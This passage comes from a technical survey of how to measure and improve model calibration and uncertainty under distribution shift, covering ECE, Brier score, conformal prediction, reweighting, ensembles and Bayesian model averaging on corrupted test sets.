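Suppose a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 at 0.9 confidence and 100 at 0.6, and gets 60 right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15. A second model assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and also gets 120 right. Its ECE is zero, and would stay near zero on similar new questions, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. A third model gets 90 right out of 100 at 0.9 confidence and 30 right out of 100 at 0.3. Its ECE is also zero, but its confidence helps identify the answers most likely to be wrong.

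Three other scores distinguish the last two models. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The full multiclass version sums the squared differences over all classes. Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Selective prediction measures the error rate after setting aside the inputs on which the model is least certain.

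| Stated confidence and accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Error rate after refusing half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (60% right) and 0.6 (60% right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.83 | 40% |
| 0.6 throughout (60% right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.9 (90% right) and 0.3 (30% right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 10% |

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) explain in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* that the Brier score splits into a calibration term and a refinement term, which depends on how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The split is 0.045 + 0.24 for the first model and 0 + 0.15 for the third. But the total also rises when the questions get harder. If the third model were given only questions like those in its 0.3 group, its Brier score would rise from 0.15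 to 0.21, though it would still be perfectly calibrated. A worse Brier score under shift therefore does not prove that calibration is worse.

Log loss has the same drawback and is also very sensitive to confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 99.99% confidence contributes 9.2 to the sum, whereas its squared error is at most 1. This sensitivity is useful if such mistakes are harmful, but it means a handful of examples can decide which of two methods scores better.

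Selective prediction depends only on the order of the confidences. If the third model had stated 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, its error rate after refusing half the questions would still be 10%. The correct order is not enough for an uncertainty penalty, which also needs the right scale. Selective prediction also doesn't prevent mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, since it refuses those inputs last.

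For numerical outputs, the usual check is interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. A method's 90% intervals should have 90% coverage. But a method could achieve this by reporting the whole number line nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time, so coverage means little without the interval widths. Coverage also counts a miss by ten standard deviations the same as a near miss.

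### Binning

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.81 confidence with 89 right, and 100 at 0.89 with 81 right. If both groups fall in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. If they fall in separate bins, each bin has a gap of 0.08, so the ECE is 0.08.

Narrower bins avoid this cancellation but contain fewer examples. Because the ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap between accuracy and confidence, random variation then shows up as error. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 0.7 confidence, its accuracy will differ from 0.7 by 0.11 on average, just by chance. With 1,000 predictions, the average difference is about 0.01. This bias matters most under shift, where labels are scarce. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta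 and colleagues, 2025) identifies sensitivity to binning and to small test sets as a major limitation of the ECE.

One fix is to put the same number of predictions in every bin, so that none is nearly empty. Another, used by Jürgens and colleagues, is to drop the bins and estimate accuracy at each confidence level from a smoothly weighted average of nearby predictions. Vaicenavicius and colleagues (2019) compare the measured error with what chance would produce. They draw artificial labels from the model's own stated probabilities many times and recompute the error each time. The model is calibrated by construction on these labels, so an observed error larger than nearly all the simulated ones is evidence of miscalibration.

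The constant 0.6 model still scores well under each of these repairs. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines language models that judge answers in unfamiliar domains, relies mainly on the Brier score and log loss and uses equal-sized-bin ECE only as a secondary check.

### Calibration belongs to a population

The forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days was calibrated only because half of those days had a west wind. It rained on 90% of the days with a west wind and 50% of the others. Suppose the climate changes so that only one day in ten has a west wind, but the chance of rain on each kind of day stays the same. It now rains on 54% of days, so if she still forecasts 70%, her calibration error rises from 0 to 0.16. She could not have predicted this from the overall frequency of rain on the original 100 days.

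Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state that a covariate shift leaves the calibration error at a given confidence level unchanged if and only if the average true probability of the inputs that receive that confidence is also unchanged. In the rain example, the average at 70% confidence fell to 54%. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs shift from mostly negative to mostly positive numbers, but each number has the same confidence and the same true probability as its negative, so the model is just as badly calibrated after the shift as before. For instance, the inputs 1 and −1 both receive a confidence of 0.75 but have a true probability of 0.5.

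Testing a model on held-out data that resemble the training data does not show whether it is calibrated far from the training data. Tomani and colleagues recalibrated image classifiers on such held-out data with temperature scaling and similar methods, but found them still overconfident on distorted images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under distribution shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Selecting methods by their calibration on held-out data could therefore favor those that are worse calibrated under shift.

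If we have unlabelled inputs from the new population, we can reweight the old examples to resemble it. Each old example gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the rain example, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a west-wind day and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for any other day. The weighted frequency of rain is then (45 × 0.2 + 25 × 1.8)/100 = 54%, which is correct, and the forecaster can adjust her 70% to 54%.

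Reweighting makes the estimate less accurate because a few examples carry most of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which gives 61 for these 100 days. If only 2 of the 100 days had been without a west wind, their weights would be 45 each and the effective sample size about 2.5. If every day had had a west wind, reweighting would be impossible. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* states that reweighting requires the change to be a pure covariate shift and the old data to cover every region where the new inputs fall.

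Dong and colleagues note that reweighting is unstable when the ratio is large or unbounded, and propose a training loss that avoids reweighting. The loss compares the average estimated probabilities for old and new inputs that receive the same confidence. These estimates come from an additional classifier that shares the original network's features and learns from the old labels. They are therefore extrapolations far from the old data, as is the confidence they are meant to correct.

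### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage. The simplest version computes the model's absolute error on each of a set of labelled examples held out from training, then adds an infinite error to the list to stand for the unknown error on the new input. The 90% interval is the model's prediction plus or minus the 90% quantile of this list, which is the 90th smallest error if there are 99 held-out examples. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, though a bad model makes the intervals wide.

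The coverage guarantee fails under distribution shift. For example, the two-input model from before was trained with weight decay on examples where $x_2$ was always zero. Its errors on held-out examples are almost entirely noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the 90% interval is the prediction ± 1.65. At $(0, 3)$ the model predicts 0, but labels there are centred on 3, so the interval contains them only about 9% of the time.

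Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repair this by giving each held-out error a probability proportional to its weight $w$. The infinite error gets the probability

$$p_\infty(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i) + w(x)}$$

where $x$ is the new input and $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the held-out ones. If the true weights are known, and the new inputs never fall where the old density is zero, the coverage guarantee holds again.

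The same formula determines the interval as overlap shrinks to zero. If $p_\infty$ exceeds 10%, the 90% quantile is infinite and the interval is the whole number line. With 99 held-out examples whose weights add up to 99, this happens for any new input with a weight above 11. At $(0, 3)$ the old density is zero, so the theorem no longer applies. As the weight grows without limit, $p_\infty$ approaches 1 and the interval remains the whole number line, which contains the true value but gives no information about it.

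The weights usually have to be estimated. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input the probability $\hat p$ of being new, the estimated weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. If the classifier does not distinguish an unusual input from the old ones, that input gets a moderate weight, and the interval is finite but has no coverage guarantee.

Their experiment used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of test values without shift and 82.2% after they resampled the test data to create a shift. Under that shift, weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more from split to split than ordinary coverage did without shift, and the smaller effective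 sample size fully explained the difference. Resampling drew every shifted input from the same pool of measurements as the held-out examples, which guaranteed overlap.

Even a valid coverage guarantee holds only on average over the new population. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method guaranteeing 90% coverage at every input, for all distributions, must produce intervals of infinite expected length, except at inputs that recur exactly.

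### Inputs chosen by a model

The weighted method assumes that the distribution of new inputs is fixed beforehand and does not depend on which training data were drawn (*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, 2024). Optimisation breaks this assumption because noise in the training examples affects which inputs the model overrates, and therefore which inputs the search proposes.

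Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift and extend the guarantee to it. To decide whether a value $y$ belongs in the interval for a designed protein, their method refits the model once for each training example $i$, leaving out that example and adding the designed protein with the label $y$. The weight of example $i$ is the probability that a search using the refitted model would propose it, divided by its probability under the training distribution. This requires a fit for every pair of training example and candidate value, although for some simple models, such as ridge regression, one fit per example is enough. The guarantee still requires overlap, so the search may only propose inputs that the training distribution could have produced.

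One test of the method used a dataset of 8,192 fluorescent protein variants with measured brightness. Each trial trained a model on 96 to 384 of them and drew a new protein with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \mu(x))$, where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted brightness and a larger $\lambda$ means harder optimisation. For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed between about 90% and 92.4%. Under the hardest optimisation with 96 or 192 training examples, however, many intervals included every brightness in the dataset. The older weights ignore the new protein's dependence on the training data, so they have no guarantee here, but in these experiments they usually made the intervals too wide.

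The intervals also helped to decide how hard to optimise. For red fluorescence, the predicted brightness kept rising with $\lambda$, but once $\lambda$ passed 2, the interval's lower bound became less likely to exceed the true brightness of a known natural protein.

With plenty of data, Fannjiang and colleagues use a simpler solution, which is to hold out some labelled examples from training. Once the model is fixed, the held-out examples are independent of the designed ones, so ordinary weighted conformal prediction applies. They did this with a neural network trained on millions of variants of a viral shell protein. Coverage was very close to 90% at every setting. Almost no intervals were infinite for $\lambda$ up to 4, but at $\lambda = 7$ more than 17% were.

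We can use the weighted formula to estimate how much held-out data this approach would need for best-of-n with a reward model. Picking the best of 1,000 answers to a prompt raises the density of the highest-scoring answers by a factor of nearly 1,000. A finite 90% interval for such an answer needs held-out answers whose weights add up to about 9,000. Weights average 1 over answers drawn from the initial policy, so this takes about 9,000 answers with known quality, and their effective sample size is only about 18. For reinforcement learning, the density ratio has no such limit.

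Best-of-n doesn't change the relation between score and quality on a given prompt. It selects by score alone, so it favours none of the answers that share a score, and the condition of Dong and colleagues holds. But the old data contain too few high scores to estimate the quality that goes with them. Reinforcement learning can be worse, because it may drift towards one kind of answer among the many that share a score.

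### Testing the epistemic part

All these checks evaluate the averaged prediction, so they don't measure whether the models behind it disagreed by the right amount. Suppose the two members of one ensemble give a 90% and a 50% chance of rain, while both members of another give 70%. The averaged forecast is 70% in both cases, so the two ensembles get the same ECE, Brier score and log loss whatever the labels are, even though only the first has any epistemic uncertainty.

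*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for the disagreement between members. It considers the set of all weighted averages of the members, which represents epistemic uncertainty properly if it contains the true probabilities. Because those can't be observed, the test checks the weaker condition that at least one weighted average is calibrated. It searches for the weights with the lowest calibration error on labelled data. To see how large an error chance would produce, it repeatedly picks random weights, draws artificial labels from the resulting probabilities and computes the error. The set fails if its lowest error on the real labels is larger than nearly all the simulated errors.

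The test covered deep ensembles of ten networks in ten combinations of dataset and architecture. Nine of the ten ensembles passed when the test examined only the probability of the predicted class, but six failed when it examined the probabilities of every class. Passing did not require high accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the unweighted average of one ensemble's predictions had a calibration error of 0.168. The best weights reduced the error to 0.015 but lowered accuracy from 83% to 76%. A dropout network that classified only 30% of the same images correctly also passed the test for the predicted class.

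Jürgens and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, criticised this test for using one set of weights for all inputs, although different members may be better in different regions. They also found that with random weights the test failed sets too rarely. In their version, a neural network learns the weights for each input from separate labelled data. In simulations, this version wrongly failed calibrated sets at about the intended rate. On real images, though, the results varied considerably with the choice of calibration error.

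A set can pass either test and still be wrong. In the west-wind example, a set whose members all forecast 70% every day passes, even though the true chances of 90% and 50% both lie outside it. A very wide set can pass too, so the result means little without a measure of the set's size. Both groups ran their tests on ordinary test images. Testing the disagreement on unfamiliar inputs would require labels for those inputs.

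### Fresh labels

Optimised inputs usually have no labels, because the optimiser has only just found them. Fannjiang and colleagues could measure coverage only because laboratories had already measured the proteins their search could propose. To get labels, a developer who optimises against a reward model has to sample answers from the optimised policy and have people judge them.

A rough check does not need many new labels. If 90% intervals cover 90% of cases, 100 labels will measure the coverage with a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is enough to notice a fall to 80%. A calibration curve for the highest scores needs more, because each score range needs its own labels. The labels also go out of date, since further optimisation moves the policy to other answers. If a larger model replaces the human judges, its mistakes will affect the measurement.

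The developer should label a random sample of the policy's answers. If she labels only those the ensemble disagrees on, she will miss the errors that all its members share.

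## Results on corrupted and shifted test sets

Blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its label, so researchers can measure calibration under covariate shift by corrupting the inputs of a labelled test set and scoring the model again. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) did this for seven methods on image, text and online advertising data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Later studies have tested their conclusions on newer networks and more realistic shifts.

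### The 2019 benchmark

The main image tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They compared an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and mean-field variational inference. They also tested two variants that needed less computation because they applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

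Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption grew. Each group of figures in the table gives the first quartile, median and third quartile of the ECE across the corrupted versions, in that order.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (25%, 50%, 75%) | ImageNet (25%, 50%, 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057, 0.127, 0.288 | 0.057, 0.102, 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022, 0.049, 0.180 | 0.031, 0.072, 0.129 |
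| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021, 0.034, 0.174 | 0.017, 0.043, 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031, 0.037, 0.110 | 0.022, 0.032, 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.029, 0.064, 0.187 | not run |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069, 0.136, 0.292 | 0.034, 0.071, 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058, 0.135, 0.275 | 0.065, 0.106, 0.148 |

The ensemble's advantage was mostly on the hardest corrupted sets. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling and dropout were slightly better calibrated than the ensemble on the easiest quarter of the corrupted sets, but clearly worse on the hardest. On ImageNet, the ensemble's ECE was at most 0.053 on three quarters of the sets, while the ordinary network's was above 0.053 on at least three quarters of them. But the ensemble's ECE still exceeded 0.11 on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. Most of the benefit came from the first five members, though ensembles of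 up to 50 did slightly better.

The ranking of methods varied with the kind of data. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but by far the best Brier score when Ovadia and colleagues rotated the images or moved them sideways by large amounts. They could not get it to work well on ImageNet or on text. For the advertising data, they simulated shift by replacing category values with random ones. The ensemble usually had the best Brier score, with a median of 0.366 against 0.385 for the ordinary network, but its median ECE was no better (0.100 against 0.097). Dropout overtook it on the Brier score once the chance of replacement passed 60%.

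In a test on bacterial DNA, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 others. The best method was right on less than 65% of the sequences it classified with at least 90% confidence.

### Temperature scaling

Engineers choose the constant $T$ in temperature scaling to minimize log loss on held-out data. Suppose a two-class network is right on 95% of held-out images but assigns 99% confidence to every prediction. A temperature of about 1.56 lowers its confidence to 95%. If the network's accuracy falls to 60% on blurred images but its raw confidence falls only to 95%, the same temperature lowers that confidence to 87%, reducing the overconfidence from 35 points to 27.

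Ovadia and colleagues found the same pattern on images, where scaling improved on the ordinary network but fell far behind the ensemble as corruption grew. On the advertising data, scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Tomani and colleagues averaged the ECE over many kinds and strengths of image distortion and found that scaling helped five of seven ImageNet classifiers. It hurt the other two, raising MobileNetV2's ECE from 0.063 to 0.143. This can happen if a network is underconfident on held-out data, because the fitted $T$ is then below 1 and raises confidence on distorted images too.

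To remedy this, they added random noise to the held-out images before fitting $T$, at ten strengths ranging from almost none to so much that the classifier could only guess. For one CIFAR-10 network, this cut the average ECE on other kinds of distortion from 0.158 to 0.053. Fitting on noisy images instead of clean ones lowered the ECE for nine of the eleven networks, but raised it from 0.045 to 0.093 for VGG19 on ImageNet.

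Roschewitz and colleagues tested recalibration on shifts that occur in practice. They trained 420 models on eight image classification tasks, with shifts such as a new mammography scanner, a different staining protocol for tissue samples or wildlife cameras in new places. For single networks, the best method was to fit the calibrator on held-out images mixed with unrelated pictures of textures, about one for every ten held-out images. Plain temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a newer method designed for shift. The pictures presumably work by raising $T$, which lowers confidence on every input. This would explain the observed trade-off between calibration under shift and calibration on familiar images.

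They also tried other training methods. One combined label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with something like 0.95, with a penalty on confident predictions. It halved the ECE under shift on two of the eight tasks when they did not recalibrate afterwards. With recalibration, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

The 2019 conclusion therefore holds for temperatures fitted only on ordinary data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), a comparison of newer image classifiers, also reports that recalibration after training can worsen calibration under severe shift, and it recommends paying more attention to the choice of architecture. A single temperature is limited because it is the same for every input. With two classes, it never changes which predictions are the most confident, so it doesn't help decide which ones to check.

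### Newer architectures

Ovadia and colleagues also concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which compared architectures instead of uncertainty methods. They evaluated 180 image classifiers from 16 families, before and after temperature scaling. If no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given model on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same was generally true on several shifted test sets, including drawings and sculptures of the same kinds of objects. The two results are compatible because calibration on ordinary data can help in choosing between networks even if it is little help in choosing which method to apply to a given network.

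Calibration declined more slowly under corruption for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use convolutions (filters that slide across the image), than for the other families. Within a family, larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images, but better calibrated under strong corruption.

Minderer and colleagues suggested that the absence of convolutions might explain the good calibration. The later results in *Beyond Overconfidence* are evidence against this, because ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had the lowest ECE under shift of all the architectures compared. BEiT, a transformer, lost the least accuracy and calibration relative to its starting point.

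The effect of pretraining (training first on a large general dataset) on calibration depends on whether the test data are shifted. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one family of convolutional models on datasets of 1.3 million to 300 million images, and one model's ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs stayed between 0.0182 and 0.0185. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers built on large pretrained models were much better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and they attributed this to pretraining rather than model size on the basis of a separate test.

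In one of Minderer and colleagues' comparisons, more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins used to compute the ECE. The Brier score and log loss gave similar rankings of the model families.

### Ensembles against one larger network

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one of its members, so its advantage might come from size alone. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their ordinary and dropout networks, and found no improvement under medium or heavy corruption. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, instead compared ensembles with equally accurate single networks, whatever their size.

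In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single, much wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way, on which most networks do worse. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images. The per-image correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

Abe and colleagues plotted performance on shifted data against performance on ordinary data for 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. Single networks fell close to a line, so one could predict a network's accuracy under shift from its ordinary accuracy. Ensembles fell on the same line. The same held for log loss, the Brier score and a squared version of the calibration error, and for dropout and ensembles that mixed architectures. Ensembles still beat their own members under shift, as Ovadia and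 colleagues had found, but a single network that matches the ensemble on ordinary data does about as well. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a model, because training a single network that matches one isn't always easy.

Their other experiment concerned disagreement itself. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $U = 1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$, which splits for an ensemble in the same way as entropy, with the variance between members as the disagreement:

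$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m) + \mathrm{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_M)$$

If one member gives a 90% chance of rain and another gives 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged forecast of 70% has an uncertainty of 0.42, and the other 0.08 comes from their disagreement.

Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, as expected. But when Abe and colleagues compared shifted and ordinary images on which the members were, on average, equally unsure, disagreement differed by at most a few percent, or by an amount that was not statistically significant, in all ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and all three ImageNet ensembles. The rise therefore came from images that made each network less sure by itself, and a single network's uncertainty would have identified the same images about as well. In contrast, they showed that exact Bayesian inference does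 produce extra variance on unfamiliar inputs, even when average uncertainty is equal.

This result is discouraging for using disagreement to find errors that individual networks make confidently. But it comes from ensembles of classifiers, whose members can disagree only when at least one is unsure or when they are confident of different classes. A reward model gives a score with no measure of confidence, so the spread between several models' scores may carry information that no single model provides.

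### What averaging does to confidence

An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members. If one member gives "dog" 90% and another gives "cat" 70%, the average is 60% for "dog" and 40% for "cat", so the ensemble is 60% confident while its members average 80%. Averaging therefore helps calibration when the members are overconfident, as networks usually are under shift. When the members are already well calibrated, it can make the ensemble underconfident.

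Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) observed both effects in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*. They tested Bayesian methods and ensembles on six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. The tasks included identifying animals in photographs from new camera locations, classifying land use in satellite images from later years and predicting star ratings from new reviewers. They removed the absolute value from the ECE so that its sign shows whether a model is over- or underconfident.

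On the image classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate than single models and usually less overconfident, even though all their members started from the same pretrained network and at first differed only in their last layers. On the animal photographs, the Laplace approximation gave the best calibrated single model, but an ensemble of such models was the most underconfident ensemble. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles are typically "only less confident, but not automatically better calibrated".

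Ensembles gave almost no benefit on the two text tasks, which used the pretrained language model DistilBERT. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that ensemble members that start close together end up at the same solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because their image networks also shared a starting point. They acknowledge that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

The text tasks also gave different results for last-layer methods, which Ovadia and colleagues had found to be little or no better than an ordinary network. Last-layer variational inference was by far the most accurate method on both tasks, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary training and was considerably more overconfident on the reviews.

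Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration under shift whichever recalibration method they used, including when the members were fine-tuned from pretrained models. They drew three members at random from a pool of classifiers with different architectures or pretrained starting points. These members were more likely to differ from one another than Seligmann's, which may explain why ensembling worked. Recalibrating each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while recalibrating the ensemble afterwards was often better on familiar data. We would expect this if averaging lowers confidence, because recalibrating the ensemble on familiar data would undo the reduction. The texture pictures that helped single networks often made ensembles worse, probably because the pictures and averaging together lowered confidence too far.

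### Medical signals

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift* (Xia, Han and Mascolo, 2022) repeated the 2019 experiment on recordings from the human body. It compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten. The three tasks were detecting COVID-19 from coughs, breathing and speech; finding abnormal breathing sounds; and recognising irregular heartbeats in electrocardiograms. On undamaged recordings, the models were right 68%, 75% and 83% of the time, respectively.

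They simulated faults that occur when people record themselves at home, such as sensor noise, a television in the background, missing segments, and clipping from speaking too close to a microphone, each at five strengths. In most cases accuracy fell and ECE rose for every method, and the ensemble was slightly better than the rest. On the COVID-19 task, the ECE of variational inference stayed steady, but its accuracy was the lowest.

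With television noise in the COVID-19 recordings, most methods became more certain as their accuracy fell. In one electrocardiogram, added noise led the variational network to mistake an abnormal heartbeat for a normal one, and the entropy of its prediction dropped from 1.09 to 0.98 (the maximum for three classes is 1.10). On the breathing task, Xia and colleagues tried to tell damaged recordings from undamaged ones by the entropy of the predictions. With the ensemble and variational inference, they were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

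They also removed the most uncertain breathing recordings, as a clinic might by passing them to a doctor. Accuracy on the remaining recordings improved but stayed well below the accuracy on undamaged data at the same threshold. Every method thus deteriorates under shift for sound and heart signals as well as images, and the ensemble still leads, though by a smaller margin. The datasets were small, with 1,000 to about 8,000 people or recordings, and the damage was artificial.

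### Errors that an average hides

Most of these experiments use moderate shifts. A classifier still recognises many blurred photographs, and a new camera location still has animals from the same list of species. Every input also has a true label, which ECE requires. Only one of the six WILDS tasks, estimating wealth from satellite images, has a numerical output like a reward model's score.

The choice of inputs matters more. Blur and television noise affect all inputs, regardless of the model's mistakes. An ensemble with an ECE of 0.03 on 50,000 images could be almost certain and wrong on 1,500 of them if its confidence on the rest were accurate, and a search for the highest score would select those 1,500.

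One test set that Minderer and colleagues used, ImageNet-A, comes closer to this situation. It consists of images that people can identify, chosen because an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified them poorly. However, the selection targeted only that network and stopped once the images were collected, whereas an optimiser that trains against a reward model keeps searching for that model's mistakes.

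## Exact Bayesian averaging under covariate shift

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout roughly approximate Bayesian model averaging, and both were usually better calibrated than an ordinary network on corrupted images. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) tested whether a more exact average does better still by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of realistic size. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the averaged prediction of a 20-layer network (ResNet-20) was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. On the strongest version of the "pixelate" corruption, which makes the photographs blocky but still recognisable, the averaged prediction was right 44% of the time, against 69% for the MAP solution.

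### Experiments with near-exact sampling

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, set out to explain this result. They used smaller networks to limit the computation needed for sampling. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For this network they drew 100 samples, with 10,000 sampler steps for each, and discarded the first ten. Each step used one pass through the training data, so the run took a million passes, against 100 for the MAP solution. Longer runs made little difference. Under impulse noise, for example, accuracy was 90.7% with 100 samples and 91.3% with 1,200.

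The table shows the accuracy of this network on the original test digits and on corrupted versions.

| Test images | MAP solution | Mean-field variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
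| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Canny edges (outlines only) | 68% | 70% | 63.3% |

A small convolutional network gave more extreme results. On digits with added brightness or fog, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten MAP solutions stayed above 90% accuracy. Rotating, shearing or moving the digits did the least harm. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average beat the ensemble on ordinary photographs but was less accurate than even a single MAP solution on every kind of noise. This does not fit the pattern that Abe and colleagues found, in which a model's accuracy on unshifted data predicted its accuracy under shift.

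Izmailov and colleagues also tested shifts other than corruption. They trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, where the Bayesian average of the convolutional networks was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP solution and the ensemble. With fully connected networks, all three methods did about equally well. When they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, another set of photographs that shares nine of its classes, the Bayesian average did better than the MAP solution but much worse than the ensemble.

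Bayesian averaging does not fail under every covariate shift. It helped in a third kind of test, where ten pixels of each training digit encoded the correct class and the test digits lacked this signal. With the convolutional network, the MAP solution classified 48.6% of the test digits correctly, the Bayesian average 64.3% and the ensemble 73.0%.

The calibration results were less one-sided than the accuracy results. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average had better mean ECE and log loss than the MAP solution, but under strong corruption it was much worse than the ensemble on both. For the strongest impulse noise and pixelation, it was also worse than the MAP solution. The extra uncertainty made up for only some of the lost accuracy.

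### Weights that the training data leave free

The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image. Black pixels have the value zero, so the weights that multiply them never affect a training prediction. As with $w_2$ in the two-input model, the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior. Every posterior sample therefore has random weights there, while the MAP solution has zeros. Noise in the corners at test time doesn't affect the MAP solution's predictions, but each sampled network multiplies the noise by random numbers and passes the result to the next layer.

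The same thing happens with any linear dependence among the inputs. A unit in the first layer receives $w^\top x + b$. Suppose every training input satisfies $c^\top x = c_0$ for some fixed $c$ and $c_0$, scaled so that $\|c\|^2 + c_0^2 = 1$. Now add $t\,c$ to the weights and subtract $t\,c_0$ from the bias. The unit's input changes by

$$t\,(c^\top x - c_0)$$

which is zero for every training example. The likelihood is the same for every $t$, so the data cannot favour one value over another. If the prior gives each weight and bias an independent normal distribution with standard deviation $\alpha$, then $t$ also has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\alpha$, before and after training. The MAP solution has $t = 0$. At a test input where $c^\top x - c_0 = d$, each posterior sample adds its own random amount $t\,d$.

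These amounts add up across directions. Izmailov and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.1$ for their digit networks and tested them on noise with a standard deviation of 3, among other corruptions. If 100 pixels had never varied in training, this noise would add a random term with a standard deviation of about 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3 to the input of every first-layer unit.

A convolutional filter slides over the image, so none of its weights belongs to a single pixel. But it acts as a fully connected layer on each small patch, so the argument still holds if the patches have a linear dependence. This explains why moving a digit does little harm, since the patches of a shifted digit look like those of the original, whereas noise produces patches that break the dependence.

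Two checks on the digit networks support the explanation. Along directions in which the training images barely varied, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Izmailov and colleagues also added noise to test images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The MAP solution was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

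An approximate dependence has nearly the same effect. If $x_2$ in the two-input model had varied in training with a standard deviation of 0.01, instead of always being zero, 100 examples would have reduced the posterior standard deviation of $w_2$ only from 1 to 0.995. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly redundant in this way. Izmailov and colleagues did not examine the weights of the ResNet-20 that produced the 44% figure, but they expect the same analysis to apply because the network was vulnerable to similar corruptions.

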